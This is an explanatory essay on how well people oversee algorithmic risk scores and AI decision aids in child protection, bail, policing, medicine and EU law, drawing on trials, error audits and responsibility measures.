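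The teams' notes give some support to the idea that the score redirected attention. With the score, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation.

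These changes are small, and the researchers chose which words to count with the tool's design in mind. Software that compared the topics in the notes did only slightly better than chance at identifying which teams had seen a score. Teams in both groups opened the tool's screen, so opening it cannot explain the difference. But seeing any number may have reminded people to consider the family's past, so the trial cannot show whether the score's value mattered.

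A better test would add a group of teams that see no score but get two written questions about who has custody and what has changed since the last report. If those teams did as well as the teams with scores, the benefit would come from paying closer attention, and the agency might not need a prediction. The test could also randomly assign other teams to see the score before or after their discussion. If the score helped only when teams saw it first, Douglas County's procedure would partly explain why its scores had so little effect.

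Each member should also write down a provisional decision before the discussion and another after it. Researchers could then count changes of mind that nobody mentions aloud, including those of people who would sincerely deny that the score influenced them.

What the researchers randomise also matters. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual cases from trials that randomise groups of decision-makers. In Colorado, the same workers handled families with and without scores. If workers learned from the scores to ask better questions, they could ask those questions about every family, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. Giving only some teams the tool for a year would avoid this, but it would require many more teams.

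### What happens when the score is wrong?

A fault in Allegheny County's tool provides some of the best evidence on whether wrong scores mislead staff. For more than two years, the system sometimes filled in a zero for facts that were in the county's records, which made many scores too low and others too high. Staff did not know about the fault but could still look up the correct records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the correct scores.

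Among reports shown with a middling score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, because among the families investigated in that range, more than half of those with wrongly low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of the reports that the tool flagged as "mandatory", and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Staff therefore resisted the error somewhat, even though closing a flagged report required a supervisor's approval. Some investigations of mistakenly flagged reports were probably justified, because a family can fall just short of the threshold and still need a visit.

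Staff may have done this without noticing the errors, because a screener who read the records and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions followed the tool's assessment of risk more closely after the county introduced the tool, so staff were not ignoring it completely. They seem to have given the score some weight but relied more on the records.

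How professionals use risk scores depends on whether they have good records and know how to read them. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had learned the job before the risk-scoring tool existed, with 16 junior screeners, who had started after it arrived. Another 49 people worked as temporary or occasional screeners.

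Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners did. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners. Junior screeners also recommended fewer investigations overall.

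The temporary staff's decisions followed the score about as loosely as those of the senior screeners, which does not fit the explanation that experience makes people rely less on a score. The temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to get into the habit of consulting it, though the researchers could not test this.

Experience did not clearly reduce the fault's effect either. Among reports without a mandatory flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. None of the groups made a significant correction when the score was too high.

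Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger. If so, staff would have more reason to question a low score than a high one. The study does not measure which decisions were best for the children, so it cannot show whether junior staff relied on the score too much or senior staff too little.

Departing from the score also reduced racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that if Allegheny County had simply followed its tool, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but interviews with staff suggest that they had a different aim.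 They looked at the whole situation described in the call and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits.

In the Colorado trial, the tool corrected people's bias instead. When teams didn't see the scores, they investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. When they did see them, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so this result is uncertain. Still, the two studies together suggest that whether people correct a tool's bias or the tool corrects theirs can vary from place to place.

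### Judges, police and prison staff

Judges in Utah rejected most of the release recommendations they saw, but the recommendations still influenced them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation. The judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and saw the assessment in about half of the cases. The percentages below are calculated from the published shares, and "released" means released without cash bail.

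| Tool's recommendation | Released, assessment hidden | Released, assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Anything stricter | 15% | 16% |

An override rate doesn't show how much a decision aid influences people unless we also know how often they would have disagreed with its advice without seeing it. Judges who saw a recommendation to release someone rejected it 72 percent of the time, which could make the tool look useless. But judges who could not see the recommendation disagreed with it 80 percent of the time, so showing it changed about 8 decisions in every 100.

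A judge who overrides a risk score may be right to do so, because the score estimates what a person will do if released, and the judge also needs to know what difference bail would make. Imai and colleagues point out that some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would be arrested again either way. Bail would prevent some people from committing a new offence, and it might lead others to commit one, for example if they lost their job because they were in jail. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups.

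The judges may have recognised risks that the tool missed. Among people whom the tool recommended for release but whose assessment the judge could not see, police later arrested 14.0 percent of those who had to post bail and 9.8 percent of those the judge released. But bail itself may also have made some people more likely to reoffend, and the raw figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

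Some of the same researchers had already tested the tool with a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Results published in 2023 showed that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis, led by Eli Ben-Michael, found that seeing it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, and that always following the tool would have been less accurate than letting the judge decide. These results come from only one judge, and the effect in Utah was larger, so they are not a sound basis for generalising about judges.

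Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored a tool meant to help with sentencing. Dasha Pruss, who published interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in 2023, heard it called "useless" and "boring". Years of opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to weaken the tool, judges were poorly informed about it, and counties had their own customs for the reports that judges read before sentencing. Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool for these reasons, rather than out of distrust of algorithms or anxiety about automation.

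Overrides are much rarer in two Spanish systems. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the calculated risk level in about 95 percent of cases. Spain introduced a new version of VioGén in 2025, so that rate may have changed. For RisCanvi, the tool used in Catalan prisons, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the result in 3.2 percent of cases.

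| Who decides | What the tool recommends | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in Utah | Release without cash bail | 72% |
| Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, 2016–17 | "Mandatory" investigation | 34% |
| Police in Spain (VioGén) | A level of risk | About 5% |
| Prison staff in Catalonia (RisCanvi) | A level of risk | 3.2% |

These rates do not show which of the four groups are more independent. In both Spanish systems, staff answer many of the questions the software uses to calculate risk. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may already have expressed that view in the answers, and so have no reason to change the result. Nobody has published a comparison like Utah's for either system, so the low rates could reflect real agreement, automation bias or too little time to think.

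The design of the software can also affect the rate. In Allegheny County, the software now preselects a decision for some reports. It selects an investigation for the highest scores and no investigation for scores of 12 or less if all the children are at least seven years old. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services reports that supervisors can change these defaults and "do so regularly", but it does not say how often. Supervisors can accept a default by doing nothing, so an unchanged default is weak evidence that anyone considered it.

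### Did anyone ask the staff how they felt?

The main results of the trials in Colorado, Northampton and Utah are about decisions and what happened afterwards, not how the people who saw the scores felt. The same is true of the studies of the fault in Allegheny County, which used the county's records. The best evidence about feelings is what people said. Eiermann and colleagues recorded workers' frustration with middling scores and their discomfort at closing a report with a score of 20, but found no principled resistance to the tool. Cheng and colleagues and Pruss interviewed staff about their experience. None of these studies measured trust, anxiety or perceived control in a way that researchers could compare with each person's decisions.

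We can't reliably infer how professionals feel about a tool from how they use it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff consulted the tool more often because they had come to trust it more, but staff may also have looked because their managers expected it, or because opening the tool had become a habit. Likewise, a judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone may trust the tool's estimate completely but want to take less risk than the local rules allow.

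Measuring feelings would add little to the cost of a trial. Before the Colorado trial, each of the roughly 170 workers in the teams could have answered McGrath's three questions about trust and one about how free they felt to disagree with the score. With 170 people, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2 between trust and reliance, slightly weaker than the one among dermatologists. They would also need each worker's own provisional decision, because a unanimous team decision does not show who relied on the score and who deferred to colleagues.

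## Does feeling in control mean that oversight works?

Feeling in control does not mean that oversight works, because a person can know they are free to overrule an aid without being able to tell when it is wrong. In laboratory experiments, people judged quite accurately how much they contributed to decisions made with an aid, but some would have done better by following it. When researchers made an AI aid for doctors progressively worse, only one doctor in eight mentioned the decline without being asked.

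### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person must meet four conditions to do this. The table applies these conditions to a supervisor who sees a low risk score for a child who is in fact in danger.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | What can undermine it |
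|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to send an investigator despite the score | An override that has no effect |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see that the score is misleading and what to do about it | Too little time, or a score that colours how the supervisor reads the file |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention and carry out a decision | Exhaustion, or work too dull to concentrate on |
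| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, while giving other interests due weight | A second role with conflicting goals, or reluctance to write a report after each override |

Sterz and colleagues require causal power to be real, so they exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Such options can give people an illusion of control, as the dummy settings in the hiring experiment may have done.

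Survey items about how easy it is to override an aid are mainly about causal power. A supervisor could give these items the highest rating and still be too tired to read the file properly, or not know what the aid's score leaves out.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, a supervisor who had no way to discover that a score was wrong could not oversee the aid effectively and would not be to blame for the result. An agency therefore cannot make someone responsible for an aid's mistakes just by putting their name on the decision.

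The four conditions are a definition, so they don't show that people can meet them in practice. They are also vague about how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that the amount needed depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI system that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its ranking and report the problem.

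### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of this requirement.

The law requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

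These rules cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in them about overseers' intentions. They also think it odd that the rules single out automation bias, when tiredness, low motivation and other biases can also impair a person's judgement. They point out too that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. A Colorado worker needs to understand both, since the model does not use the new allegation.

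People who are aware of automation bias, or who believe that a system needs oversight, may still fail to resist the bias. The oversight question in the brainstorming workshops measured only the belief that oversight is needed.

These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the date that applies to them can generally stay in use without meeting the requirements, unless their design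 changes significantly.

The Commission's text shows no changes to the wording of Article 14, but the 2026 regulation weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no test of effectiveness, such as the share of errors that an overseer must catch. Technical standards may fill part of this gap. Sterz and colleagues expect courts will still have to decide what "effective" means in particular cases.

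### Felt influence and actual influence

To compare perceived control with actual control, researchers need a measure of how much a person's own judgement affects decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one, which they call responsibility. It concerns what a person contributes to decisions, not whether the person deserves blame. For an aid that gives one of two answers, the formula is:

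responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the aid's advice. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible decisions, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's decision for someone who hasn't seen the aid's advice, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they have seen it.

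Suppose an aid recommends investigating 50 of 100 reports and closing the other 50. A worker follows 45 recommendations of each kind and rejects 5. The worker therefore investigates 50 reports in total, so H(X) is 1. Among reports with the same recommendation, the worker follows the aid 90 percent of the time, so:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The worker's responsibility is 0.47 / 1, or 47 percent. It would be 0 percent if the worker always followed the aid and 100 percent if the worker's decisions were unrelated to its advice.

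A high responsibility figure does not necessarily mean that oversight works. The worker's ten departures from the aid's recommendations could have corrected ten mistakes or rejected ten good recommendations, and the figure would be 47 percent either way. If the aid were wrong in only one case in 100, a perfect overseer would correct just that case and have a responsibility of about 8 percent.

A low figure is also ambiguous. A worker who studies every file and independently reaches the same conclusion as the aid has a responsibility of 0, and so does a worker who never opens a file. Douer and Meyer measure a person's *unique* contribution, so they count agreement as adding nothing. The difference matters for oversight because only the first worker would notice if the aid went wrong.

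Douer and Meyer tested the measure in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In the first of two experiments, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject those that probably came from a defective batch, in which the rectangles were longer on average. A red or green light showed how an aid had classified each rectangle. Half of the students had an easier task because the lengths in the two batches overlapped less. Every student worked with both a good aid, which classified 87 percent of items correctly, and a poor one, which classified 69 percent correctly.

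The researchers calculated how much responsibility an ideal decision-maker would take and compared it with how much the students took. They also asked the students three questions about their own contribution, such as whether they could have done about as well without the aid. These questions are similar to measures of perceived control, but they cover how much people influenced decisions rather than how free they felt to do so.

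| Student's task | Aid | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

On average, students felt they contributed more when they had more influence. Across the six combinations of task and aid in the two experiments, average felt contribution and average measured responsibility correlated at 0.94. As with trust and reliance, a strong correlation between averages does not mean that each student's feelings were accurate. In the researchers' statistical models, felt contribution depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed.

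But students could sense their influence accurately and still use it badly. Those with the harder task and the good aid knew that they were contributing less than they did with the poor aid, but they still contributed far more than they should have. Based on a rough conversion of the researchers' figures, they scored the equivalent of 84 percent correct, compared with 87 percent for the aid alone, so they would have done better to copy the light every time. Students with the easier task and the good aid scored the equivalent of about 90 percent, which was better than the aid alone.

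In the second experiment, another 30 students did the harder task with two aids that were equally good at telling the batches apart. One was much more cautious and showed a red light for 65 percent of the good items. Its green light was right 99 percent of the time, but students gave it far too little weight. They rated this aid's ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other. The false alarms seem to have lowered their opinion of all its answers, even the reliable green lights. People at an agency might react the same way to a risk score that raises many false alarms but whose low scores are very reliable.

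Unlike most assessors, the students learned after every decision whether they were right. Without that feedback, people's sense of their own contribution could be much less accurate.

People seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had a meaningful choice. A low rating of perceived control may therefore be a useful warning that staff lack the power to act, but a high rating is less informative because it does not show whether they would recognise a mistake.

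### Do people notice when an aid gets worse?

Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the person and the aid stay the same over time. Real aids can get worse, as the fault in Allegheny County's tool showed. A randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice such a change. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the results.

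The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI aid for classifying heart sounds and reduced its reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 6 of the 48 (12.5 percent) volunteered that the aid had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 percent said it had.

A reliability of 0 implies that the aid got every case wrong in the last stage, so a doctor could be right only by rejecting its advice. The doctors were right more than half the time, so they must have disagreed with the aid often. Yet most of them did not conclude that it had broken down. A doctor who disagrees with an aid may think that the case is unusual, or doubt their own hearing, and then judge the next case without considering the earlier disagreement.

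The doctors had causal power, because they could reject any answer, but they seem to have lacked epistemic access. A survey about how easily they could override the aid would probably have missed this problem.

Gradual failures are especially hard to see from individual cases. Suppose a doctor and an aid choose between two possible answers, the doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the aid 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent of cases. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60 percent, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44 percent.

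In ten cases, that is an increase from two or three disagreements to four or five, which could easily be chance, but in 1,000 cases it is an increase from about 260 to 440, which is far too large to be chance. A hospital that combined its doctors' records could therefore detect the failure long before any one doctor could. Neely reports that the researchers also favour monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

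The experiment has important limits. It covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the doctors were still in training, and the aid failed much more abruptly than most real aids would. In the last stage, the researchers made what the doctors heard conflict with what they saw. This may have made the cases themselves harder, so the aid's bad advice may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

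The doctors also had much less to check the aid against than the Allegheny staff, who could look up the correct records.

### Does making people think first help?

One possible remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think the case through. In the best-known form, people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Other forms include a checklist, a delay, and a request to rule out an alternative.

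In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI system listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. In the forcing designs, people made a first choice without help, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

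People who used the forcing designs relied less on the AI when it was wrong than people who saw its suggestions and explanations straight away. But even with these designs, people followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

People also found the designs that most reduced over-reliance more difficult, and they preferred and trusted them less. An agency that chose between these designs by asking staff which they preferred would probably choose one that made errors harder to catch. On average, the forcing designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may give the least help to those most inclined to accept an aid's answer.

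In the heart-sound experiment, cognitive forcing, which required doctors to form their own view before seeing the aid's answer, did not improve their performance overall. In the last stage, these doctors were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the aid's answer first.

The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. Someone who looks again at a picture of a meal can see that the AI has overlooked the rice. Thinking harder about a heart sound may not reveal anything new, particularly when the sound and the picture conflict. Cognitive forcing makes people use the information they have, so it should help most when that information is enough to expose the error.

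That would explain why forcing did not help the doctors, but not why those who decided first did worse in the last stage. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 doctors, so chance may account for some of the 13-point gap. The doctors' first answers would help explain the rest. If those answers were mostly right, the aid must have led doctors to change them, but if they were already poor, the cases were the problem.

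Recording staff's own answers before they see the aid's could be worthwhile even if it does not improve decisions, because it shows the organisation how often staff disagree with the aid. Without that record, when staff change their minds and accept one of the aid's mistakes, the organisation cannot see the disagreement that would have revealed it. Recording a first answer takes extra time on every case, and may lead staff to reject more good advice.

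Research on cognitive forcing also casts doubt on whether awareness is enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which intervening at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common reasoning errors. Article 14's provision on automation bias is closer to the teaching approach.

A compulsory check does not necessarily make people think either. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes using an AI tool for reviewing research literature. The tool would not continue until they had approved its search plan, selected the papers and accepted the final report. Even so, 22 people (34.9 percent) reported high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Another 22 were neutral, and 19 reported low trust.

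Islam and colleagues measured an attitude and do not conclude that the 22 people would skip the checks. Some people may have thought that "additional" meant checks beyond the compulsory ones. But one click was enough to pass each checkpoint, so the tool could record that someone had approved a report without showing that they had read it.

About 70 percent of the participants also said they would prefer more opportunities to intervene manually. People may want more control over an aid without intending to check it more carefully. Islam and colleagues suggest more demanding checks where an error would do the most harm, such as making users open a cited source before accepting a claim. Similarly, before closing a low-scoring report, a child protection supervisor could be required to write down what the caller alleged and why it did not need a visit.

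### Should rules rely on human oversight?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government, including documents about Allegheny County's tool. Green argues that most of the available research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

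In Green's view, such a policy can be worse than useless. A government might hesitate to use a tool that is often wrong or biased, but feel safe using it if a person makes the final decision. If that person cannot catch the tool's mistakes, the policy has made a bad tool easier to adopt without making it safer. It also lets agencies and suppliers blame front-line staff when something goes wrong, which would put those staff in the moral crumple zone.

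Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves people's judgements and that the planned oversight works. The agency would have to let the public review this justification, and could not use the tool without approval. Green does not propose removing people from decisions or banning all algorithms.

Some financial regulators have expressed similar doubts. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that keeping overall accountability is more important. A bank's managers would then have to answer for what an AI system does, whether or not an employee had approved each decision.

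Douer and Meyer argue that as aids become much better than the people who use them, people will have less to contribute, even if they still make the formal decision. An organisation can then let the aid decide, give people more influence and accept worse results, or keep a person in place merely to satisfy a rule. Douer and Meyer warn that the last option can expose people to blame for outcomes they barely affected.

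This argument is strongest where the aid and the person have the same information. It is weaker for the Colorado workers, who have heard the new allegation, unless a future aid could assess the allegation too.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but argue against dismissing oversight before deciding what it requires. If overseers fail because they have no time or cannot understand an aid's output, an organisation can change those conditions. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people recognise them later, and the Allegheny fault as a case where staff caught errors. The Colorado trial gives further reason to think that child-protection workers can use a score well when they keep the final say.

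*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing tools for overseers, adds that the work should be motivating and give people a chance to master it. This is sensible because bored people stop paying attention. But the paper links causal power to whether overseers *perceive* their contribution as meaningful. The students who did worse than their aid show the danger of treating that perception as the same thing as causal power. A well-designed job could make people feel more useful without making them better at finding errors.

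Effective oversight may depend as much on colleagues as on the software. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop the expertise they need for oversight by working with each other, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. A precise-looking score may make someone less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Developers also need to hear from users, because a screener who spots a strange score can protect the family in that case, but the fault may affect other families until someone repairs the tool.

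Banks presents a theory and does not test it. The theory fits the two Douglas County cases in which a score changed a team's decision, because in both a worker voiced a concern and the rest of the team acted on it. But colleagues can also wrongly reassure each other.

The two sides partly agree. Green would allow human oversight where evidence shows that it works, and Banks agrees that professionals alone often fail to prevent bias in decisions made with AI. They differ most on what to do when nobody knows whether oversight works. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not use the tool until it had evidence that oversight works. Under a rule that only requires a competent person with the right to override the tool, the agency could start using it without that evidence and might never learn whether oversight works.

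Neely suggests a practical way to find out, which is to plant known errors among the cases that people review and measure how many they catch. An agency would also need to count how often its reviewers reject correct advice. If e is the share of the aid's recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers correct, and w is the share of right recommendations that they wrongly override, then oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

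c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct 60 of those errors. If they also override 10 percent of the 900 correct recommendations, they add 90 errors, and the total rises from 100 to 130. If they override only 5 percent, they add 45, and the total falls to 85. An agency may still accept more errors in total if the ones reviewers prevent, such as leaving a child with an abuser, are much more serious than the ones they add, such as an unnecessary visit.

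A child-protection agency should run such a test on closed cases, because a planted low score on a live report could put a child at risk. It would also need cases where it later learned what had happened to the child, and these may not be typical. Staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the agency should expect them to miss more errors in their everyday work.
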